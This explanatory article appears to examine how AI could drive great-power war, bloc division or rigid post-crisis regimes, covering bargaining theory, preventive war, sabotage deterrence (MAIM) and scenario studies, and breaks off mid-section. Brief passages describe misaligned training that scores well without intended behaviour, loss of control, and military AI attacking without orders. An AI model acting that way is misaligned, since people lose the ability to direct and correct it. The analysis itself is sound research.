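# Artificial intelligence, war between states and hostile blocs as a path to catastrophe

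## What the claim says: three outcomes and the ways AI could bring them about

One argument about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is that advances in AI could draw governments into wars they would otherwise have avoided, make those wars more destructive, divide countries into hostile blocs, or bring on a crisis from which a rigid political order emerges. This argument concerns states, whereas much writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns what AI systems might do by themselves or what criminals and terrorists might do with their help. The states that matter most are the great powers, those able to fight any other state on roughly equal terms, which today are chiefly the United States, China and Russia.

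The argument is that AI could make an existing danger more likely, faster or worse. It does not need AI to be the sole cause of a disaster. The great powers had nuclear weapons and territorial disputes long before language models existed. How much AI matters depends on how dangerous the situation already was and on how far AI changes it.

### The three outcomes

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of hundreds of millions of deaths or worse, or a lasting collapse of human prospects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets a lower threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and reserves "existential" for risks that threaten humanity's long-term potential. The Second World War, which is usually estimated to have killed 70 to 85 million people, was a catastrophe by Chin's definition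 but not by the one used here. A probability of "catastrophic war" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which threshold it uses.

War between states is the easiest of the three outcomes to measure. A naval clash that killed thousands and disrupted trade for a year would be terrible but far below either threshold. To cause hundreds of millions of deaths, a war would probably have to involve large-scale use of nuclear weapons, an engineered pathogen, or a breakdown of food supplies that killed more people than the fighting.

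A hostile bloc is a group of states that share technology, trade and security arrangements with each other and restrict a rival group's access to them. Such a division raises prices, slows research and presses smaller countries to choose a side, but it does not kill people directly, and the world can endure it for a long time. The Cold War lasted four decades without direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union, although Chin notes that their rivalry made local wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense. The division leads to catastrophe if the two blocs go to war, or if they fail to act together against another danger that requires both of them.

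A conservative post-crisis regime is a political order that survivors or victors set up after a disaster, restricting technology and institutional change to prevent another. Suppose that a war fought with AI weapons kills fifty million people and the remaining governments ban advanced computing. If the ban lasts twenty years and a later generation can repeal it, the world has lost some growth and some medicines, and may have gained some safety. The regime would be a catastrophe if it became locked in, meaning very hard to reverse, because it could then leave humanity permanently poorer and less free, or unable to meet the next danger. Such a lasting collapse of prospects counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies under the regime. People's prior views matter more for this outcome than for the other two, since someone who expects further AI development to end in disaster may see a durable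 ban as a rescue.

### What kind of AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. There is no agreed test for whether it has arrived. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", though its executives said only that the model could mark AGI's arrival. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field of thought. However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites a White House statement that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so an American official who speaks of "SI" usually means ordinary AI.

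A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. A lead in AI would have to turn into military or economic power faster than rivals could copy it or deter its use, so having a better chatbot would not be enough. A government that believes a rival is close to a decisive advantage has a reason to act early, so the belief can be dangerous even if it is wrong.

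Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. It can arise from ordinary training. Developers commonly train a system by scoring its results, and if the score doesn't capture what they want, the system may score well without behaving as they intended. Loss of control is more serious, because AI systems act against human intentions and humans can no longer stop or correct them. Chin distinguishes a sudden form, in which one system rapidly becomes superintelligent and overpowers its makers, from a gradual one, in which AI takes over so much work that people slowly lose their autonomy. If a drone fires on the wrong ship and its crew then switches it off, that is an accident rather than a loss of control, though it could still start a war.

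In late 2026 both AI and the rivalry between America and China are moving fast. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which also reports that employees of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have described unreleased models that are even more capable and harder to control. The same article says a mathematician used a research version of Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Two communities of formal verification specialists say they have checked the proof, it reports. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* estimates that Chinese developers have for some time trailed American ones by only about six months. That gap may now widen, because an American rule in force since 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced computing power in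 overseas data centres, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) explains. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

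### Four different claims

"AI raises the risk of war" can mean several things, and a fourth claim often travels with them:

- AI makes crises between states more frequent.
- AI makes a given crisis likelier to become a war.
- AI makes a war, once begun, deadlier.
- AI weakens the cooperation that states need against other dangers.

Any of these can be true while the rest are false. Suppose navies replace crewed patrol aircraft with drones. Because no pilot dies, they may shoot down each other's drones often, and each incident may be easier to settle. Crises would then be more frequent but less dangerous, and we could learn little about the danger of war from how often incidents occur.

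*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes six pathways. Several concern the origin of crises. A state that gains a large advantage from AI might see new opportunities for aggression, and a rival that fears such a shift might consider a preventive war to stop that state from becoming stronger. A government facing economic upheaval at home might turn public anger on a foreign enemy, and a military AI system might attack something without orders. Other pathways concern escalation. Decision-support software that gives wrong or hawkish advice could cause leaders to miscalculate, and the prospect of fewer casualties on their own side makes starting a war more tempting.

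None of the six is about making a war deadlier, and the prospect of fighting with fewer losses even suggests a less deadly war, at least for the attacker. The argument that AI could make war deadlier has to come from elsewhere, such as Chin's account of how AI tools could make biological weapons easier to design and produce.

The RAND researchers conclude that these pathways are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight and international institutions add further restraint. These factors mainly limit escalation, so crises could still become more common. They also have little bearing on the claim about cooperation.

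That claim rests on the logic of racing, which means developing AI faster and less carefully than one would without a rival. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, who describes a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would be safer with restraint, yet each speeds up for fear of falling behind. The same report describes this reasoning on both sides. U.S. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that hurried safety laws would lose the race to China, and according to the Carnegie scholar Leia Wang, China's government sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead.

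Still, a shared danger can give rivals something to discuss. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and that he said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. It is therefore unclear whether AI helps or hurts cooperation overall.

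### The risk as a product of three factors

Crisis frequency, escalation and deadliness fit together in one formula:

yearly risk = P(crisis) × P(war given crisis) × P(catastrophe given war)

The first factor is the chance that a serious crisis between great powers breaks out in a given year. The second is the chance that such a crisis turns into war, and the last is the chance that such a war passes the threshold for catastrophe. All the numbers in the following example are invented to show the arithmetic.

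| Factor | Without the AI advance | AI multiplies it by | With the AI advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(crisis) | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| P(war given crisis) | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| P(catastrophe given war) | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Yearly risk | 0.0002 | 4.5 | 0.0009 |

Although none of the multipliers exceeds two, together they raise the yearly risk by a factor of 4.5, from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,100. If the yearly figures stayed constant for thirty years, the cumulative risk would be about 2.7 per cent, against 0.6 per cent without the AI advance. If better intelligence and early warning instead halved the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and the other two multipliers stayed at 1.5, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 4,400, slightly above the original 1 in 5,000.

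In the table, AI's contribution as an "accelerant" is the difference between the figures for the same world with and without the AI advance, which is 0.0009 minus 0.0002, or 0.0007. Attributing the whole 0.0009 to AI would blame it for quarrels that the great powers would have had anyway. The comparison needs a stated baseline, because "without the AI advance" could mean a world without any AI or one in which AI stops at today's level. The second is more useful for questions about the coming years. Nobody can observe the world without the advance, so every estimate of AI's contribution rests partly on judgement. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is compatible with a large contribution from AI, because humans could start the war under pressures that AI had increased.

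The formula does not include weaker cooperation because that affects other dangers, such as pandemics or loss of control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that those dangers carry a yearly risk of 0.001 and that weaker cooperation raises it by half. That adds 0.0005, nearly as much as AI added in total to the risk of war in the example.

Multiplying factors in this way has a published precedent. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask how smaller wars affect the danger of a war between great powers. One of their models multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the rate at which such crises become wars, and then by an "instability effect". A value of 1.0 means that smaller wars make no difference, and a higher value means that they increase the danger. They judge only whether this effect rises or falls, without estimating its size, and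 warn readers not to mistake a likely increase for a large one. They also warn that a common cause, such as the spread of AI capabilities, can act through several pathways, so an analyst who treats the pathways separately may count it twice. The three factors above have the same weakness, since mistrust, for example, both produces crises and makes them harder to settle.

History provides limited evidence about how likely a crisis is to become a war. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War, none of which led to direct war between them. They attribute this to successful crisis management under constant danger, and cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. This explanation is plausible, but the record would look the same if nuclear deterrence had been very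 robust. The difference matters for AI because faster weapons and faked information could plausibly damage crisis management, which relied on trusted channels and having hours to decide, but would do less to remove the fear of nuclear retaliation.

### Why the risk is second-order

Chin compares six kinds of catastrophic AI risk, from biological weapons to geopolitical conflict, along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether it falls on outsiders, and its "order". A first-order risk follows directly from the development or use of AI. A second-order risk is an unintended consequence of some earlier effect, as when automation causes mass unemployment, which then leads to political breakdown. Geopolitical risk is the only one of the six that Chin classes as second-order outright. In the paper's pathway, an AI race raises tension between states, any event may then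 set off a confrontation, and war follows.

The hazard in this pathway is the destabilised relationship between states, whereas in most of Chin's other pathways it is something an AI model can do, such as help to design a pathogen. The remedies are therefore diplomatic, and testing a model before its release would reveal almost nothing about the danger. AI's part in a war would also be hard to establish afterwards, because an inquiry would find a collision at sea or a disputed border, with the AI race as background. Chin describes a coherent route to war but does not estimate how likely it is.

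However, the label does not fit every risk in the debate. A military system that attacks without orders, or software that misleads a president in a crisis, does harm through its own use, which makes it a first-order risk by Chin's definition. Testing and human oversight can help directly with such risks.

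## Theory: when a coming shift in power makes war rational

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end ought to agree on that outcome in advance instead of fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight anyway, even when their leaders think clearly about their own interests. The best-known argument that AI could cause a war between great powers applies one of his answers to AI.

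Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, such as control of a strait. The first would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. War is worth 0.6 to the first state (0.7 minus 0.1) and 0.2 to the second (0.3 minus 0.1). Any division that gives the first state between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than war would. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a bargain that both prefer to war exists whenever fighting causes any loss.

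### Two reasons why bargaining fails

One reason is private information. If the second state believes that the first would win only half the time, it may offer 0.45, and the first state will refuse because it expects 0.6 from war. The first state can't convince the second just by announcing its true strength, because a weak state would make the same claim to get a better deal. A strong state may also not want to reveal a weapon that the enemy could learn to counter.

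AI adds to this difficulty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. If one government's hackers had secretly compromised the other's systems, both governments might also enter a confrontation expecting to win. But Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), suggests that fear of undetected hacking should lower a government's confidence in any complex operation. If both sides feel that fear about equally, starting a war becomes less attractive.

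Fearon's other answer needs no secrets and no misjudgement. A commitment problem is the inability of a state that is growing stronger to promise credibly that it will not exploit its strength later. To see how it can cause a war, let the prize be worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 now, but with probability only 0.2 after its rival's AI advance. War costs each side 0.1 a period, and a war fought now settles both periods. For the declining state:

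- fighting now gives (0.7 − 0.1) + (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2
- peace gives at most 1 + (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.1

The 1 is all of today's prize, the most the rising state could concede. The 0.1 is what the declining state could still get by fighting tomorrow. If the rising state makes the only offer then, it will offer exactly that much. So the declining state attacks, even though both sides know all the numbers.

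The rising state also loses by this war. It gets 0.4 from fighting, but would have got 0.9 from peace even if it had handed over everything today. If it could commit to leaving its rival 0.4 tomorrow, the declining state would get 1.4 and the rising state 0.6, and both would be better off than at war. But the declining state knows today that the rising state will have no reason to give more than 0.1 tomorrow.

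Small changes to the example restore peace.

| Change to the example | Fighting now | Peace at best | Better choice for the declining state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.1 | Fight |
| War costs 0.5 a period | 0.4 | 1.0 | Settle |
| Its chance of winning falls only to 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Settle |
| Even odds that the AI advance changes nothing | 1.2 | 1.35 | Settle |
| A war now settles only the first period | 0.7 | 1.1 | Settle |

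When war costs 0.5 a period, the declining state would not fight tomorrow, so it can expect to get nothing then. It still prefers today's concession to war. It would be indifferent between the two if war cost 0.2 a period.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, developed the idea in his 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem*. He argued that the danger comes from shifts that are large and fast. If a state's chances of winning a war fall from 0.7 to 0.2 over twenty years, its rival can keep the peace with a modest concession at each step. If they fall that far in one year, no concession the rival can make that year is big enough. Much of the dispute about AI and war is therefore about how quickly AI would shift power.

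### The argument for preventive war over AI

The declining state in the example fights a preventive war. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, answers an attack that the state thinks is imminent. The argument that AI could lead to preventive war has five premises:

1. The first state to build sufficiently advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage.
2. Its rivals would see this coming.
3. They would believe that the leader meant to use the advantage against them.
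4. An attack on the leader's AI projects would work.
5. The attack would cost less than waiting.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put their survival first, then America has a reason to race for superintelligence and its rivals have a reason to fight before America wins. The people most eager to win that race usually accept that superintelligence would bring such an advantage, and Katzke and Futerman argue that this should worry them.

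In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash set out a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and apply it to AGI. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines whether a state might attack to deny a rival the advantages of AGI or to secure them for itself. Most writing concerns the first motive, but a state that reached AGI first could also strike to remain the only one with it.

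### Whether the advantage would be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an influential essay that AGI would "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage" (quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*). In his chapter, Fearon responds to such claims at length, arguing that AGI is very unlikely to undo the central effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

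Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 2 per cent of China's and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme. Fearon compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and a side with a weaker army can outbid its opponent if it cares more.

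A state with AGI could escape this only with a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost simultaneously. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, so even an excellent AI system could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could meanwhile deploy more decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move submarines into a lake. A defence would have to stop both missiles that change course at random and small bombs that agents had smuggled into cities. Fearon adds that some limits apply to any intelligence. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose an attack route, no computer can predict the choice without information about the toss.

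This argument makes two changes to the numbers in the worked example, and either one removes the declining state's reason to attack. On matters of survival, that state's prospects never fall as far as 0.2, and the loss from war rises well above 0.1.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that such reasoning applies to superintelligence. They suggest that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection and replies that if we may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it would be foolish, he says, because we couldn't trust even our own government with it. Each side has a point, but the gorilla comparison supports uncertainty about the outcome and gives no reason to expect a disarming strike in particular.

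Timing is a greater weakness in Fearon's case. The countermeasures he describes take years to build, and he accepts that AI could weaken a rival's current ability to retaliate. The rival would then rush to restore that ability, which brings its own dangers. He also accepts that an early lead could help a state seize territory that neither side regards as vital. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AI-driven war could therefore begin over limited territory and still escalate.

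### What rivals see and believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in another chapter of the same collection that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it is or what it could really do. So Fearon could be wrong about how safe we are even if he is right about the technology. The newsletter Import AI, discussing Burdette and Demelash's paper, similarly says that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI".

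*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives reasons both for and against thinking that China's leaders expect such a shift in power. China has capable spies and a strong interest in watching American projects, whose security is probably too weak to keep them out. But influential people in China seem more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model will ever lead to superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to let America build superintelligence first and then copy it, in which case an attack would be counterproductive and espionage would be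 the priority.

A government that did expect an American breakthrough would also have to guess what America would do with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "trampling" to describe what a rival would fear most, which is that a state with an overwhelming advantage would use it to end the rival's existence as an independent state. The paper observes that it makes little difference to this fear that private companies build American AI. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state.

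According to Patell and Guest, a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is on track to get it, and that America would want to dominate others. In the worked example, the declining state should attack only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the AI advance will cut its chances to 0.2 rather than leave them at 0.7. If it gave each of these propositions a 90 per cent probability and treated them as independent, it would be about 73 per cent sure, and peace would still be the better choice. But this result depends on the rising state conceding the whole of today's prize. If it concedes only 0.8 of the prize, the threshold falls to 40 per cent.

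Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter that uncertainty is the main danger. She thinks the riskiest time is the "pre-AGI zone", when no government knows how far its rivals have come, what they intend or what they would not tolerate. Similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons, she notes, led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She concludes that a quick advance to AGI, open enough for others to follow, might be safer than a slow and secret one. AGI could then help governments simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid misunderstandings. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter, thinks speed is itself a danger because competitors take fewer safety precautions when they rush.

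Kreps's argument addresses private information, not the commitment problem. The two states in the worked example know everything about each other and still fight. Openness could even make war more likely, because a rival that is only half sure of the coming shift has a reason to wait, which it may lose once it sees the test results. Published results would therefore be most reassuring if they showed that the leader's advantage was small or slow to arrive.

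Her timetable also looks dated. She assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but OpenAI has already welcomed the world to "the AGI era". If that slogan is premature, the argument over whether AGI has arrived is an example of the ambiguity that worries her.

### Whether an attack would work, and at what price

In the example, a war now settles the future for good, but an attack on AI projects might only delay the shift in power. Mueller lists the possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins. But America's AI industry is large and spread over many sites, and Mazarr judges that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If a failed attack leaves the declining state with the losses from fighting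 and the same bleak future, the attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent.

If China or America attacked the other, the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iran had none when America bombed its nuclear programme in 2025. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training a model, but they also give reasons to think it possible. America accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw its rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, already divides the two powers. Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation and thinks that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel much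 the same. To them, waiting might look almost as bad as war.

An open attack thus requires a government to be very confident in several doubtful premises, while covert sabotage requires far less confidence. Suppose that a secret cyberattack would set the declining state back only 0.02 and that success would keep its chances at 0.7. Success would then raise the value of its future from 0.1 to 0.6, a gain of 0.5, so the attempt is worthwhile even if it has only a one in twenty chance of succeeding. Mueller makes the same point, arguing that when an attack demands little of the attacker, there is little reason not to try it, however poor the odds.

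The calculation leaves out retaliation, which depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker. Attacks small enough to hide also tend to do less damage, but Mueller warns that something smaller than a war can grow into a small war, which can then become a big one. A government might sabotage a rival's AI work believing it could deny involvement, only for the victim to trace the attack and retaliate. This is a more plausible route to war over AI than a deliberate decision to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. It is also easy to overlook in estimates of preventive war, because neither government would have chosen war.

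### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The most discussed proposal for managing this danger would make sabotage official policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They named it after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

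According to the argument that Mazarr quotes and summarises, if one country tries to gain sole possession of superintelligence, its rivals are in danger from the system if the country loses control of it and from the country itself if it doesn't. The rivals therefore won't wait. They will covertly sabotage the training of new models and, if that fails, physically attack data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none will try for a monopoly. The wider strategy also includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and remaining competitive, but Mazarr considers the threat of sabotage its linchpin.

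In terms of the worked example, the threat is meant to prevent the shift in power. Whether it can do so depends on the premises already discussed, especially the fourth, because a government will not give up superintelligence for fear of an attack that wouldn't work.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is the best-known critique, and Mazarr restates its main points. Neither side could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons, he argues. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. A country that advanced fast enough could reach superintelligence before it was attacked and then prevent the attack. Worst of all, the result would be what the critics called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other with near-paranoid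 intensity.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Neither superpower could gain by striking first in the Cold War, because the other would always have enough weapons left to retaliate, and this kept the peace. Under MAIM, each side must be able and ready to strike first.

A commentary in AI Frontiers defends the proposal against the charge that sabotage is unilateral and coercive. It argues that the pursuit of total dominance is what deserves this description, and that a rival that threatens to disrupt such a project is defending itself. It also predicts that norms will change as more people see what is at stake, so that building superintelligence unilaterally may come to count as a serious escalation. This is a reasonable answer about who would be to blame, but it does not make the moment to strike easier to recognise, and two governments that both sincerely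 believe they are acting in self-defence can still start a war.

Even so, the critics' case depends partly on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one state could dominate the others. If he is right, MAIM addresses a crisis that will not occur. If progress is sudden, governments may be tempted to sabotage rival projects whether or not anyone has adopted sabotage as a doctrine, and an agreed understanding of what would provoke it might be better than none. The criticism also comes from only a few people. Mazarr and Mueller wrote the RAND critique with Rehman, and each has since proposed an alternative, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate assessments would be.

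Mueller's own chapter places MAIM among a broader set of options. A country can discourage attacks on its AI projects by protecting them, by threatening to retaliate, or by reassuring its rivals and rewarding them for holding back. These methods can conflict. For example, leaving data centres exposed to sabotage might reassure a rival but rules out protecting them. The threat of retaliation in kind is also weak against a country that is losing the race, because that country would gladly give up its own AI industry to cripple a stronger one.

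### Making restraint credible

The commitment problem would disappear if the rising state could bind itself. Patell and Guest adapt a small game from the work of Fearon and Powell to ask how America might convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if it could.

State A may be restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first sends a signal, such as a public promise. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would reduce each side's payoff by c. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive A gains V from using it and a restrained A gains nothing, while B ends up worse off than if it had started the war.

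Suppose that A signals restraint with a promise, and would lose m by breaking it. An aggressive A will keep the promise only if m is at least as large as V, the value it places on world domination. If V is 10 and a ruined reputation is a loss of 3, A gains 7 by breaking the promise, so B should not trust it. Nor can A prove its restraint by spending money up front. A restrained state and an aggressive one would both pay to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive one has more to gain, so B cannot tell from the payment which kind of state A is.

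AI makes the problem harder in two ways. Decisive power would weaken almost any penalty, because a state that dominated the world would have little reason to fear other countries' disapproval, and sums that look huge today might seem trivial to it. Intentions can also change, so a rival may believe the present American government and still wonder about the next one, or about how the temptation of such power might change anyone.

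Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that would still apply after the shift in power. America could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, with the host agreeing to destroy them if America attacked anyone. It could build "active shields", weapons that physically cannot fire unless an enemy has attacked first. Or it could install mechanisms that disable its own data centres if they detect an American first strike. But a dominant state might seize the chips back, an operator might trick a weapon's sensors into registering an attack, and rivals would struggle to verify that America had no other weapons or data centres. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think America is very unlikely to agree to them today.

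Milder measures are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action. Patell and Guest expect no single step to be enough. But if rivals already have doubts about the danger, several steps together might keep them from concluding that war is worthwhile. Talks alone are less reassuring, because a state can make friendly statements without giving anything up. The incident channel that America and China agreed on in 2026 is therefore useful mainly as a place to negotiate commitments that require real concessions.

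### Riding out the transition

Another approach is to make an attack less useful and a rival's lead less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that America make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. Their strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's similar alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by both powers not to attack each other's AI projects.

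In the worked example, a resilient industry lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, perhaps below the 80 per cent that a rival would need. Countermeasures help the side that is behind, because its prospects fall less when the other side advances. Rideout has an advantage over promises of restraint because a country that can protect itself doesn't have to trust the leader. China could adopt the same strategy without America's permission.

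Protection has to be in place before the danger arrives, however, and its costs come early. Mueller warns that private companies own most of what needs protecting in America and may resist measures that make them less efficient. A half-finished programme could also provoke an attack. If a rival has been relying on the option of sabotage, seeing data centres move underground may persuade it to act while it still can. Mueller's view that most protective measures threaten nobody therefore holds only if the rival was not counting on being able to attack.

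## Written scenarios: how blocs and wars come about in them

A model with two states and one prize can show why a fast shift in power makes war tempting, but it leaves out allies, chip factories and a president who backs down at the last moment. Several research groups have tried to include these by writing scenarios of the coming years. The scenarios differ on which conditions lead to war, and much of the difference comes from choices the writers made before they began.

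### How researchers build a scenario

Researchers usually start with a few uncertain variables and give each one two or more values. Each combination of values describes a possible world. The researchers discard the combinations that make no sense or don't interest them, and write a story for each one that remains.

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) combined two variables to produce eight scenarios. The first is whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely. The second is who ends up stronger: the United States, its adversaries, neither of them, or nobody, because development stops. The researchers tested an early set of scenarios in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, and then revised it.

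Every possible outcome for who ends up stronger appears in this grid both in the worlds with one leader and in the worlds with several. The grid therefore cannot support the conclusion of Pavel and colleagues at RAND that the concentration of AI development is perhaps the most crucial factor. They based that conclusion on interviews, mostly with AI experts, and they acknowledge that the scenarios may share the interviewees' blind spots.

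*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European research organisation, starts from more variables. Its team listed 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether America leads China by less than a year. Nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. CFG says the team removed pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped what was left, and asked 20 outside experts for criticism. The team ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings.

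CFG judged that an AI arms race was unrealistic unless AI could already speed up AI research, which alone removed 128 of the 512 combinations. The team also left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered them less useful for planning, though not unlikely. Since these exclusions shaped the final set of ten endings, the number of bad ones is no evidence of how likely a bad future is.

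*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves (five speeds), how well people can control it (two levels) and how many developers are at the frontier (three options). Of the 30 possible combinations, the workshop considered five, which the organisers chose because they illustrate neglected risks.

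Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as one story, period by period, without using a grid. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing an ending in which the race continues, they added a more hopeful one in which developers slow down.

Unlike a forecast, a scenario describes something that could happen without stating how likely it is. Pavel and colleagues looked for outcomes with large effects, even improbable ones, and CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. Only *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy, and its title is easy to misread. When it appeared, its writers considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the rapid progress they describe for 2027 could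 plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

### How the blocs form

In "Cold War 2", one of the RAND worlds, two blocs emerge because AGI is within reach of more than one country but too expensive for most. America and China both invest heavily and try to keep research and resources from each other, but this fails and they end up with roughly equivalent AGI. The RAND team classes this as a world that strengthens America's adversaries because America loses its clear economic and military lead.

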